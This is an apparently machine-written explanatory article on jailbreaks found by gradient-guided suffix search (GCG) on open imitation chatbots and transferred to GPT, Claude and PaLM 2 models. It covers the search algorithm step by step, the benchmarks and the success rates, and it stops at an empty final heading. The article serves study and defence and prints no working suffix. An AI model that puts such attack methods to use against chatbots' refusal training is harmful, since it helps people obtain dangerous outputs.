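# Jailbreaks optimized on imitation language models and transferred to proprietary chatbots

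## Imitation chatbots and adversarial attacks before July 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used small, openly available chatbots to compute strings of text that made those chatbots answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see, and worked far better on OpenAI's GPT models than on Anthropic's Claude.

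The paper appeared in July 2023. Two of the three open models used to develop the attack were versions of Vicuna, a free chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this training might explain the pattern. Earlier work on image classifiers and the many cheap chatbots built in the spring of 2023 made the suggestion plausible at the time.

### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

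A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, it computes for each token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the prompt is $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probability of a particular answer of $H$ tokens is a product with one factor per token:

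$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

In these terms, a refusal is an answer with a high probability given a certain prompt. An attacker looks for a change to the prompt that shifts probability from the refusal to other answers.

Developers deliberately train chatbots to refuse some requests. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model trained only on internet text follows instructions poorly, probably because such text contains few instructions paired with answers. The model also reproduces the bias and toxicity of its sources. Instruction tuning corrects some of this by training the model further on example tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. RLHF is the best-known kind of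 preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on answers to copy. Developers can train refusals with either method, using example answers that decline or comparisons in which the declining answer is preferred.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training. Early jailbreaks were written by hand. Some users told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying the harms of language models and asked it to help write examples of what a model should not say. Carlini and colleagues remark that such anecdotes were hard to study scientifically. An automatic search would be easier to study, but the best search methods need access that ordinary users lack. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the probability of a given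 output. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which customers query the model through an API (an interface for programs) and cannot see its training data, architecture or next-token probabilities.

### LLaMA and the models built on it

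Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models released in early 2023, gave academics a strong model with weights they could inspect. Meta had trained it on about a trillion tokens of publicly available data, which took 135,000 GPU-hours for the version with 13 billion parameters. LLaMA was not a chatbot, but making it behave like one cost a few hundred dollars.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed on 13 March how to imitate a proprietary model. The Stanford group started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more for under $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models blind, preferring Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms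 of use prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

Distillation means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Gudibande and colleagues call this model imitation when the teacher is a black box, meaning that the student's developers don't know the teacher's architecture or training data and usually have only its text to learn from. An imitation model is an open model fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger, usually proprietary one.

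Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a team of students and academics at several universities. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), describes how the team gathered about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The team filtered out some that were inappropriate or low quality and fine-tuned LLaMA on the rest, computing the training loss only on the chatbot's replies. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took one day on eight GPUs and cost about $300. GPT-4 judged the answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score, in what the team called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". LMSYS released the weights but not the conversations.

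The announcement mentions no separate safety training for Vicuna. It says the model has "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety", and the team used OpenAI's moderation tool to screen users' inputs to the online demo. Vicuna therefore most likely learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in the shared conversations.

Koala, a closely related model, came out of Berkeley a few days later. Gudibande and colleagues list it with Alpaca and Vicuna as an attempt to imitate a proprietary model broadly. Its licence on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, requires users to follow the terms of LLaMA, OpenAI's terms for generated data and the terms of ShareGPT.

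Zou and colleagues built their attack using Vicuna and the 7-billion-parameter version of Guanaco. Both are fine-tuned LLaMA models, but their training data came from different sources. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced Guanaco to demonstrate a way of fine-tuning very large models on a single GPU. Guanaco's training data came from OASST1, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations whose guidelines explicitly forbid contributors to use GPT models. Dettmers and colleagues trained it directly on the top-ranked reply at each turn, about 9,000 examples in all, without RLHF. According to the paper, Guanaco was the only top model in its comparison trained without proprietary data, whereas Vicuna was "the result of distillation from OpenAI GPT models".

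Some GPT text may have got into Guanaco's training data despite the rule against it. One of Guanaco's sample answers in the paper begins with an apology and the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT had made familiar by then. But unlike Vicuna, Guanaco was not built to copy ChatGPT. Both models are based on LLaMA, so a weakness they share could come from LLaMA as easily as from fine-tuning.

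### What imitation copies

Gudibande and colleagues built their own imitation models to measure how much of ChatGPT a model like Vicuna reproduces. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversation data. About 50,000 of the examples came from ShareGPT, 27,000 from a public corpus of ChatGPT answers and 10,000 from chat servers where people talked to ChatGPT bots. Crowd workers, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

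Imitation looked much less effective on tests of knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31, while the larger LLaMA scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it. When the researchers instead trained the same LLaMA only on some 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of this type of question, its score rose to 27. Broad imitation like Vicuna's did not improve scores on any of the benchmarks they tried.

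The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the unmodified LLaMA produced a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. With more imitation data, the models also gave less toxic responses to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to refuse as ChatGPT does.

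This part of the paper matters most for jailbreaks because an imitation model, though it knows far less than ChatGPT, has acquired some of ChatGPT's refusal habits, which a jailbreak has to overcome. The evidence is indirect, since an automatic toxicity score does not establish that the two models refuse the same requests. It is even weaker evidence that they refuse through similar internal computations, which a gradient-based attack exploits.

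### Substitute models in image recognition

People who attack image classifiers had been training copies of their targets for years. They use adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. In a standard illustration, a network mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign after a change too slight for a person to notice. An adversarial example *transfers* when it is made for one model (the source) and also fools another (the target). *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls transfer even more intriguing than the examples themselves, and links the surge of interest in it to its use against black-box models.

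How easily adversarial examples transfer depends on the models involved and the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, ranks transfer as easiest between networks with the same design but different training data, harder between different designs for the same task, and hardest between networks for different tasks. According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), attacks that seek any wrong label transfer easily between models of one type, while attacks that seek one particular wrong label tend not to produce that label on the new model.

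An attacker who cannot see inside a model can therefore craft adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) made transfer more likely by training the other model on the target's outputs. Their attacker has no large training set and sees only the label the target gives each input. The attacker starts with a very small set of images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, queries the target for their labels, and trains a local network, the substitute, on the results. The attacker then computes the directions in which the substitute's output changes around each image, moves a step in those directions to create new images, queries the target for their labels, and trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the substitute approximates the target's decision boundaries, where a change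 in the input changes the label. The attacker can then use any white-box method to produce adversarial examples on the substitute and send them to the target.

In the main experiment, the target, a network trained and hosted by the company MetaMind, mislabelled 84.24% of the images. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same two rates for an attack that needed only 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues attribute the success to similarity between the decision boundaries of the substitute and the target, and they observed that the two models' gradients correlate. The type, number and size of the substitute's layers had relatively little effect.

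The closest precedent in text is an attack on machine translation. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained imitation models on translations from Google, Bing and Systran. They used the imitations' gradients to choose replacement tokens in English sentences, and the altered sentences also misled the commercial systems. Some of the attacks were universal. For instance, one meaningless phrase commonly made Bing drop any text that came after it.

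Wallace and colleagues also measured the similarity of teacher and student using BLEU, a score of the overlap between two translations. In a simulation, a student with the teacher's architecture and source sentences reached a BLEU of 69.7 against the teacher's output. Two models of that architecture that were trained on the same original data, and differed only in their random starting point, reached 62.1 against each other. Training on a model's outputs therefore produced a closer match than training on that model's own training data. This was a good reason to expect attacks to transfer more easily between teacher and student than between separately trained models, because the student also learns the teacher's errors and quirks, which adversarial examples exploit.

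It is less clear how much imitation improves transfer. Adversarial examples also transferred between classifiers that did the same task but had never learned from each other, so the high success rates against MetaMind, Amazon and Google cannot be attributed entirely to copying. It was also unclear whether jailbreaks would behave like untargeted attacks on image classifiers, which seek any wrong answer and transferred well, or like targeted attacks, which seek a particular answer and transferred badly. A jailbreak resembles a targeted attack because it requires the chatbot to comply. But if a chatbot faced with a harmful request has roughly two options, to refuse or to comply, any push away from refusal may be enough.

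### Text attacks in June 2023

None of this threatened ChatGPT without an automatic attack that worked reliably on an open chatbot, and nobody had one a month before Zou and colleagues' paper. An attacker on an image model can follow the gradient in small steps because pixels vary almost continuously, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker on a language model can't take small steps between them.

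Carlini and colleagues tried two of the best methods then available. GBDA optimizes a probability distribution over tokens instead of the tokens themselves. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) had introduced the other method, ARCA, in March in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. ARCA changes one token at a time. It ranks every possible replacement with a gradient-based approximation, computes the exact score for the highest-ranked ones, and keeps the best. In the test, the attacker was allowed 30 adversarial tokens and succeeded if the output contained a chosen toxic phrase. As on a real chatbot, the attacker could not change the markers that close the user's message and open the reply.

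| Model | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA, tuned for chat only | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 1% |

These rates are for adversarial tokens placed after the question, the easier position overall. Even Vicuna's 8% slightly overstates the attack's success, because the test was a simple search for the phrase and counted a response in which Vicuna swore as instructed and then added that it was kidding.

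Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacks had failed on Vicuna because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak. They used brute force to find inputs that make GPT-2 produce a rare next token, so that every test case had a known solution, and then ran ARCA and GBDA on those cases. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Because both methods failed on most cases known to have solutions, their failure against a model does not show that the model is safe. Attacks with images gave further evidence that the models were not robust. An optimized image made open chatbots that accept images, including two built on Vicuna, produce the chosen toxic text every time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimizer might achieve the same with text alone, and GCG, the search algorithm in Zou and colleagues'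 paper, confirmed this within weeks.

Limited evidence from March suggested that text attacks on a small open language model could transfer to a large closed one. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with a two-token toxic comment and gave them to GPT-3 davinci-002, a much larger OpenAI model. GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and toxic text for 20%. Some of the prompts printed in the paper are so suggestive that many English language models might complete them with toxic text, which could explain part of the agreement. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, before GPT-3, so it cannot have learned from GPT-3's outputs, and some of the transfer therefore happened without imitation.

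## How the gradient-guided suffix search works

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search algorithm of Zou and colleagues, looks for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker adds after a request to stop the model from refusing it. The request stays the same. The chat software then adds its usual markers and a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which the attacker cannot change.

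The search needs white-box access to a model and a score for how close that model is to complying. GCG changes one suffix token at a time and uses the score to choose the change. Most of its parts had appeared in earlier work, and Zou and colleagues attribute its success to how they combined those parts.

### Why the target is an opening

To get a score, the attacker picks a text that the reply should begin with and computes how likely the model is to produce it. If $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ are the tokens of that target text and $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt including the suffix, the loss is

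$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3. The search lowers the loss by changing only the suffix tokens. Computing the loss takes one forward pass, or one run of the model over a text. The attacker feeds in the prompt with the target already attached and reads off the probability of each target token.

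The target is an affirmative opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain" for a request to write a poem about rain. The rest of the answer is left open. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete answer as the target, but saw that it would prescribe one wording when many would do, including some that the model is more likely to produce. It would also tie the suffix to a single request, and they wanted a universal suffix, one that works on many requests.

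Carlini and colleagues had given a computational reason for a short target a month earlier. To score whole answers for harmfulness, an attacker would have to generate each answer token by token and then compute gradients back through every step, while a fixed opening needs only a single pass. They also found that a model whose reply begins with harmful text keeps producing it without further adversarial control, so the opening is a reasonable stand-in for the rest, although the loss does not measure what follows it.

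Repeating the request in the target helps prevent the search from choosing a suffix that changes the task. If the target were just "Sure", a text suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word. A one-token target would be simpler, and had often been enough in attacks that used images.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

GCG's usual suffix has 20 tokens and LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. Even trying every single-token change would take 640,000 forward passes at each step of the search.

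Gradients offer a shortcut because a language model converts tokens into continuous quantities straight away. The software can represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that holds a 1 for the token in question and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a table gives the token's embedding, the list of numbers on which the rest of the model operates. The arithmetic works equally well when the entries are fractions. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write the embedding of a mixture of tokens with proportions $\pi_j$ as

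$$\mathbf{e}(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j \, \mathbf{e}(j)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. No user can type such a mixture, but the loss is a smooth function of the proportions and therefore has a gradient. The gradient at one suffix position has $V$ entries. Each entry estimates how fast the loss would change if the attacker mixed a little of that token into the position.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this gradient to fool a classifier that sorted news articles by topic. They described replacing token $a$ with token $b$ as a vector with $-1$ in the place of $a$ and $+1$ in the place of $b$. The estimated change in the loss is then a difference between two entries of the gradient:

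$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_a}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that produces the gradient) give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. GCG favours tokens with the most negative entries because it lowers the loss on the target opening, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to raise the classifier's loss on the correct topic.

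The estimate extends a straight line from the current token. It should be accurate for mixing in 1% of a new token, but an actual swap replaces the whole token, and the loss does not follow a straight line that far. Jones and colleagues write that first-order approximations degrade with distance.

*ADAPT* (2026) measured how badly these estimates degrade in a related task, the search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. Among replacements drawn from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, those that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly over the ranks. The estimate favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others that would have helped. When the candidates came from a method that did not use the gradient, the best-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the improvements. The gradient therefore gives some information, at least in that task,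 but too little to identify the best replacement, so the attacker has to run the model on each serious candidate and compute the true loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a vocabulary of only five words: good, morning, lamp, river and seven. The request is "lamp", the one-word suffix is currently "seven", and the target reply is "good morning". With this suffix, the probability that the model starts its reply with "good" is 0.10, and the probability that it then continues with "morning" is 0.50. The target's probability is $0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.05$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$.

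The gradient entries and the other probabilities in this table are invented too. The estimated loss for "river", for example, is $3.00 + (-1.5 - 0.5) = 1.0$.

| Suffix | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | Probability of "good morning" | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven (current) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| river | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| lamp | −0.7 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| morning | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
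| good | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.03 | 3.51 |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose "river", which would raise the loss from 3.00 to 3.91. Running the model on the two words that the gradient ranks highest leads the attacker to reject "river" and choose "lamp". The best word, "morning", ranks third, so a shortlist of two misses it. It may rank higher in the next step, which computes a new gradient with "lamp" as the suffix.

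### The search loop

The full algorithm does the same with 20 positions and a real vocabulary. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, each step went as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 suffix positions and shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries at each. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Draw 512 of these swaps at random. Each produces a candidate suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
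3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
4. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

They ran 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 candidate evaluations. The search is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate at each step without looking ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The published algorithm adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if the current suffix was better, so the loss can go up between steps. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as gradient guidance combined with random search. That seems right, since the gradient's ranking is a weak guide to individual tokens.

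### Earlier optimizers

GCG builds directly on *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which searches for prompts that reveal what a language model already knows, such as whether a film review is positive. AutoPrompt also shortlists tokens by gradient and checks them with forward passes, but at each step it picks one position and tests replacements only there. GCG tests candidates across all positions. This small change made GCG much more successful on the harder tests, with the same number of forward passes per step. This is likely because some positions have no helpful swap at a given step, and AutoPrompt can spend the whole step on one of them.

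Two other methods work with continuous quantities for as long as possible. Guo and colleagues' GBDA stores its distribution over tokens as a table of scores. At every step it adds random noise to the scores and converts them into mixtures of tokens, through which gradients can flow. At the end it samples actual tokens from the optimized probabilities. Guo and colleagues note that a sample can fail even when the optimization has succeeded, so they draw several and test them.

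Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced PEZ in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) and used it mainly to find text prompts for image generators. PEZ keeps a continuous prompt in memory, finds the real token nearest to each position, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the continuous prompt. Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to attack chatbots with continuous prompts, known as soft prompts. But a soft prompt usually doesn't correspond to any text, and public chatbots accept only text. PEZ and GBDA both have to convert the continuous prompt into real tokens, and neither tests individual token swaps in the process.

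GCG differs little from a method published in 2020, but nobody had used this approach on chatbots before. Zou and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers were held back by their focus on text classifiers, where a changed sentence counts as an attack only if its true label stays the same. When Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted their word swaps to close synonyms and similar safe changes, they could create only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. A jailbreak has no such restriction, so the suffix can be gibberish.

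### One suffix for many requests and several models

To make a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests. Each request $x^{(j)}$ has its own target, because the target repeats the request, but they all share one suffix $p$. With several models as well, indexed by $m$, the search minimizes

$$\sum_{m} \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_{m,j}\big(x^{(j)} \,\Vert\, p\big)$$

where $\Vert$ means that the suffix follows the request. The attacker also adds up the gradients to make the shortlist. Zou and colleagues clipped each gradient to a standard length first, which limits how far any one request can dominate. They started with a single request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the whole set.

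Summing over inputs also had a precedent in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which averaged gradients over a batch of inputs to find short phrases that misled a model on all of them. A suffix can become partly universal even without this step. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), most of 1,200 suffixes, each optimized for one request to Google's small Gemma 2 model, also worked on at least 2% of the other requests.

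Summing gradients over models is easy if the models share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens and numbers them. Every gradient then has the same number of entries, and each entry refers to the same token in every model. With different tokenizers, entry 500 might stand for "lamp" in one model and a comma in another, so adding the two would make no sense. Attacks that optimize embeddings can't sum gradients this simply even when the tokenizer is shared, because models of different sizes usually have embeddings of different lengths.

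For the attacks they meant to transfer, Zou and colleagues summed over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and in one run also over both sizes of Guanaco. All four are LLaMA models and use its tokenizer. Zou and colleagues say they chose these models largely for simplicity and that other combinations are possible.

The finished suffix is ordinary text, so an attacker can paste it into any chatbot, as Zou and colleagues did with several closed ones. The suffix may not work on the new model, whose tokenizer may split the text into different tokens from those the search optimized. Wen and colleagues had already noted that text prompts found on one model can be used on another, while soft prompts cannot because embeddings differ between models.

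### AdvBench and the results on open models

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to measure how well the search works. It contains 500 harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. For a string, an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact text. For a behaviour, it succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. An uncensored version of Vicuna wrote the items from examples they supplied. AdvBench has since grown to 574 strings and 520 instructions, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025).

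The main experiments were white-box, meaning the researchers tested each suffix on the model they had optimized it on. The models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chatbot with much more extensive safety training. In the tests on single strings and behaviours, the researchers ran a separate search for each of 100 items. In the universal test, they optimized one suffix on 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 others. The table gives attack success rates (ASR), the share of items on which the attack worked.

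| Model and method | Exact strings | Single behaviours | Universal suffix, held-out behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B: GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B: PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B: AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B: GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

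AutoPrompt did practically as well as GCG on Vicuna's behaviours, although ARCA, a refinement of the same approach, had mostly failed on Vicuna a month earlier. The two tests differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the success on Vicuna came from switching to an affirmative opening. GCG improved on AutoPrompt where the task was harder, on exact strings and on Llama-2.

The comparison with AutoPrompt is also the fairest in the table, because both methods had the same number of candidates per step. PEZ and GBDA optimized 16 sequences at once for 500 steps. If each step took one gradient per sequence, they used about 8,000 passes through the model, compared with GCG's 256,000 evaluations. More computation might have improved their results, but their success rates were so close to zero that they probably would not have caught up.

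Surprisingly, Llama-2's 84% for a universal suffix is higher than its 56% for suffixes optimized for individual requests. However, the universal search used far more computation because it evaluated each candidate on up to 25 requests. Chance may also have played a part, since the 84% comes from a single suffix, while the 56% averages over 100 separate searches. The held-out behaviours were also not entirely new, because AdvBench contains near-duplicates. Even the 15 behaviours printed as examples in the paper include two requests for instructions on identity theft. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a later benchmark of 100 behaviours that takes 18% of them from AdvBench, was designed to include each behaviour only once.

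The rates also depend on the judge, the rule, person or model that decides whether an answer counts as compliance. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared the rule-based judge from Zou and colleagues' work with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 answers. The rule wrongly counted 23% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG's success rate on a very small Qwen model was 93.3% when the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases and 62.6% when GPT-4o was the judge.

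Chao and colleagues ran GCG again on the JailbreakBench behaviours, with Meta's Llama Guard classifier as the judge. It succeeded on 56% of the behaviours with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and on only 2% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama Guard is strict, and missed 47% of the answers that human experts counted as jailbreaks. That could cut a success rate roughly in half, but it does not explain a fall from 56% to 2% on Llama-2. The different behaviours or details of the prompt set-up probably contributed. GCG's success on Vicuna therefore looks solid, but its success on Llama-2 depends heavily on the test conditions.

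### What a search costs

Chao and colleagues measured GCG's running time and memory use to compare it with PAIR, their own attack, in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. With the default settings, GCG took 1.8 hours per behaviour on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and used 72 gigabytes of its memory. At that rate, separate searches for 100 behaviours would take about 180 GPU hours.

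Jain and colleagues put the budget for a suffix optimized on two models at 513,000 model evaluations. They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where one to five gradient computations can be enough. A universal suffix takes more computation to find than a suffix for one request, but the attacker runs the search only once. Trying the suffix on another chatbot then takes a single query per request.

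## The July 2023 transfer results and the distillation hypothesis

Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on five commercial models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and PaLM 2, the model behind Google's chatbot Bard. In their headline result, the attack worked for 87% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Claude 2, with a request counted as a success if any one of four suffixes worked. A single suffix optimized only on Vicuna worked for 34% of requests on GPT-3.5 and for none on Claude 2.

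The gap between the two companies is large either way. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers might explain it, but their data only partly fit this explanation. The experiment also could not rule out the simpler explanation that the GPT models were easier to jailbreak by any method.

### The transfer experiment

The researchers ran GCG three times on the same 25 harmful behaviours. Two runs used both sizes of Vicuna and differed only in their random seed. The third run added the two Guanaco models. From each run, they kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models. They then joined the three suffixes end to end to make a fourth.

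They then tested the suffixes on 388 behaviours that the search had not used. The OpenAI targets were gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt4-0314, both snapshots from March 2023. The paper's "Claude 1" was claude-instant-1, which was faster and cheaper than Anthropic's main model. The other targets were Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

For the GPT and Claude models, the researchers set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at 0 a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. But Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) note in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that gpt-4-0314 gives varying answers even at 0, so repeating the experiment could change a few results. The researchers ran PaLM 2 at its default temperature of 0.9, which they found more likely to produce harmful answers. They took eight answers for each prompt and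 counted a success if any complied.

The paper says that deciding whether an answer complied may take human judgment. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, call the judge a "brittle string-based metric", which looks for set phrases in the answer. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* and Angell and colleagues both warn that such judges overstate success. The bias is probably larger for prompts with a suffix than for plain requests, because gibberish makes a confused answer more likely.

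The researchers compared the suffixes with two baselines: the request alone, and the request followed by a plain English instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | none | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" instruction | none | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
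| One suffix (better of two) | Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | Vicuna and Guanaco | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Best of all four | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

### One suffix or the best of four

The Vicuna-only rates are the most direct measure of transfer from an imitation model. They are slightly inflated because the researchers had two suffixes and reported the one that did better on the test.

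In the best-of-four figures, a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it. This is a sensible measure of the danger to a vendor, because an attacker can also try all four with a few extra queries. It is less useful for judging how well an attack transfers from one model to another. On GPT-3.5, the long suffix alone reached 79.6%, and the three short ones added only seven points. On PaLM 2, no single suffix got above 36.1%, but together they reached 66.0%, which means that different suffixes worked on different requests.

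On GPT-4, the longer, joined suffix did worse than the short ones. Zou and colleagues found that the model often could not interpret the resulting prompt and so responded with a request for clarification.

Presentations of the work usually gave the highest numbers. The main chart in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides by Wang, Zou and colleagues, puts the best-of-four rates next to the rates for the request alone, which compares up to four attempts with one. A fairer comparison for GPT-3.5 is 34.3% or 47.4% against 1.8%, which is still a very large effect.

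The eight tries per prompt make PaLM 2 hard to compare with the other models. Suppose that every answer from PaLM 2 had the same chance $p$ of complying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight complies is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^8$$

and this equals 31.7% when $p$ is about 4.7%. Requests differ in practice, and PaLM 2 may have complied with some of them nearly every time, in which case the average rate per answer would be higher. It must lie somewhere between 5% and 32%. The GPT models had only one try per prompt, so PaLM 2 may have been about as vulnerable to the Vicuna suffix as they were or several times less so. For the best-of-four figure, PaLM 2 had up to 32 tries at each request.

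The paper also gives two sets of results. Its text reports 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, while its table has 86.6% and 46.9%. With 388 requests, the difference is 5 requests for GPT-3.5 and 26 for GPT-4. The text attributes its figures to suffixes optimized on the two Vicuna models, whereas the best-of-four row in the table includes the suffix also optimized on Guanaco. Journalists repeated the numbers in the text, as in TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* (2023). The table is probably the better source, since it breaks the results down by suffix and Wang and colleagues use its figures.

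Some of the paper's successes also involved manual work. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them to work. The paper's Claude 2 example needed a manually written exchange before the harmful request. The table's results include neither kind of help, so its 2.1% is the better estimate of how often the suffixes alone worked on Claude 2.

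Zou and colleagues also tested open models: Pythia-12B, Falcon-7B, ChatGLM-6B, MPT-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Stable-Vicuna. They report success rates close to 100% on several of these and a much lower rate on ChatGLM-6B. They describe the plotted rates in one place as the highest among the three suffixes and in another as the average. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B alone nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. This was the easiest case for transfer because the models were all built on LLaMA and fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations.

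### The hypothesis and the proposed test

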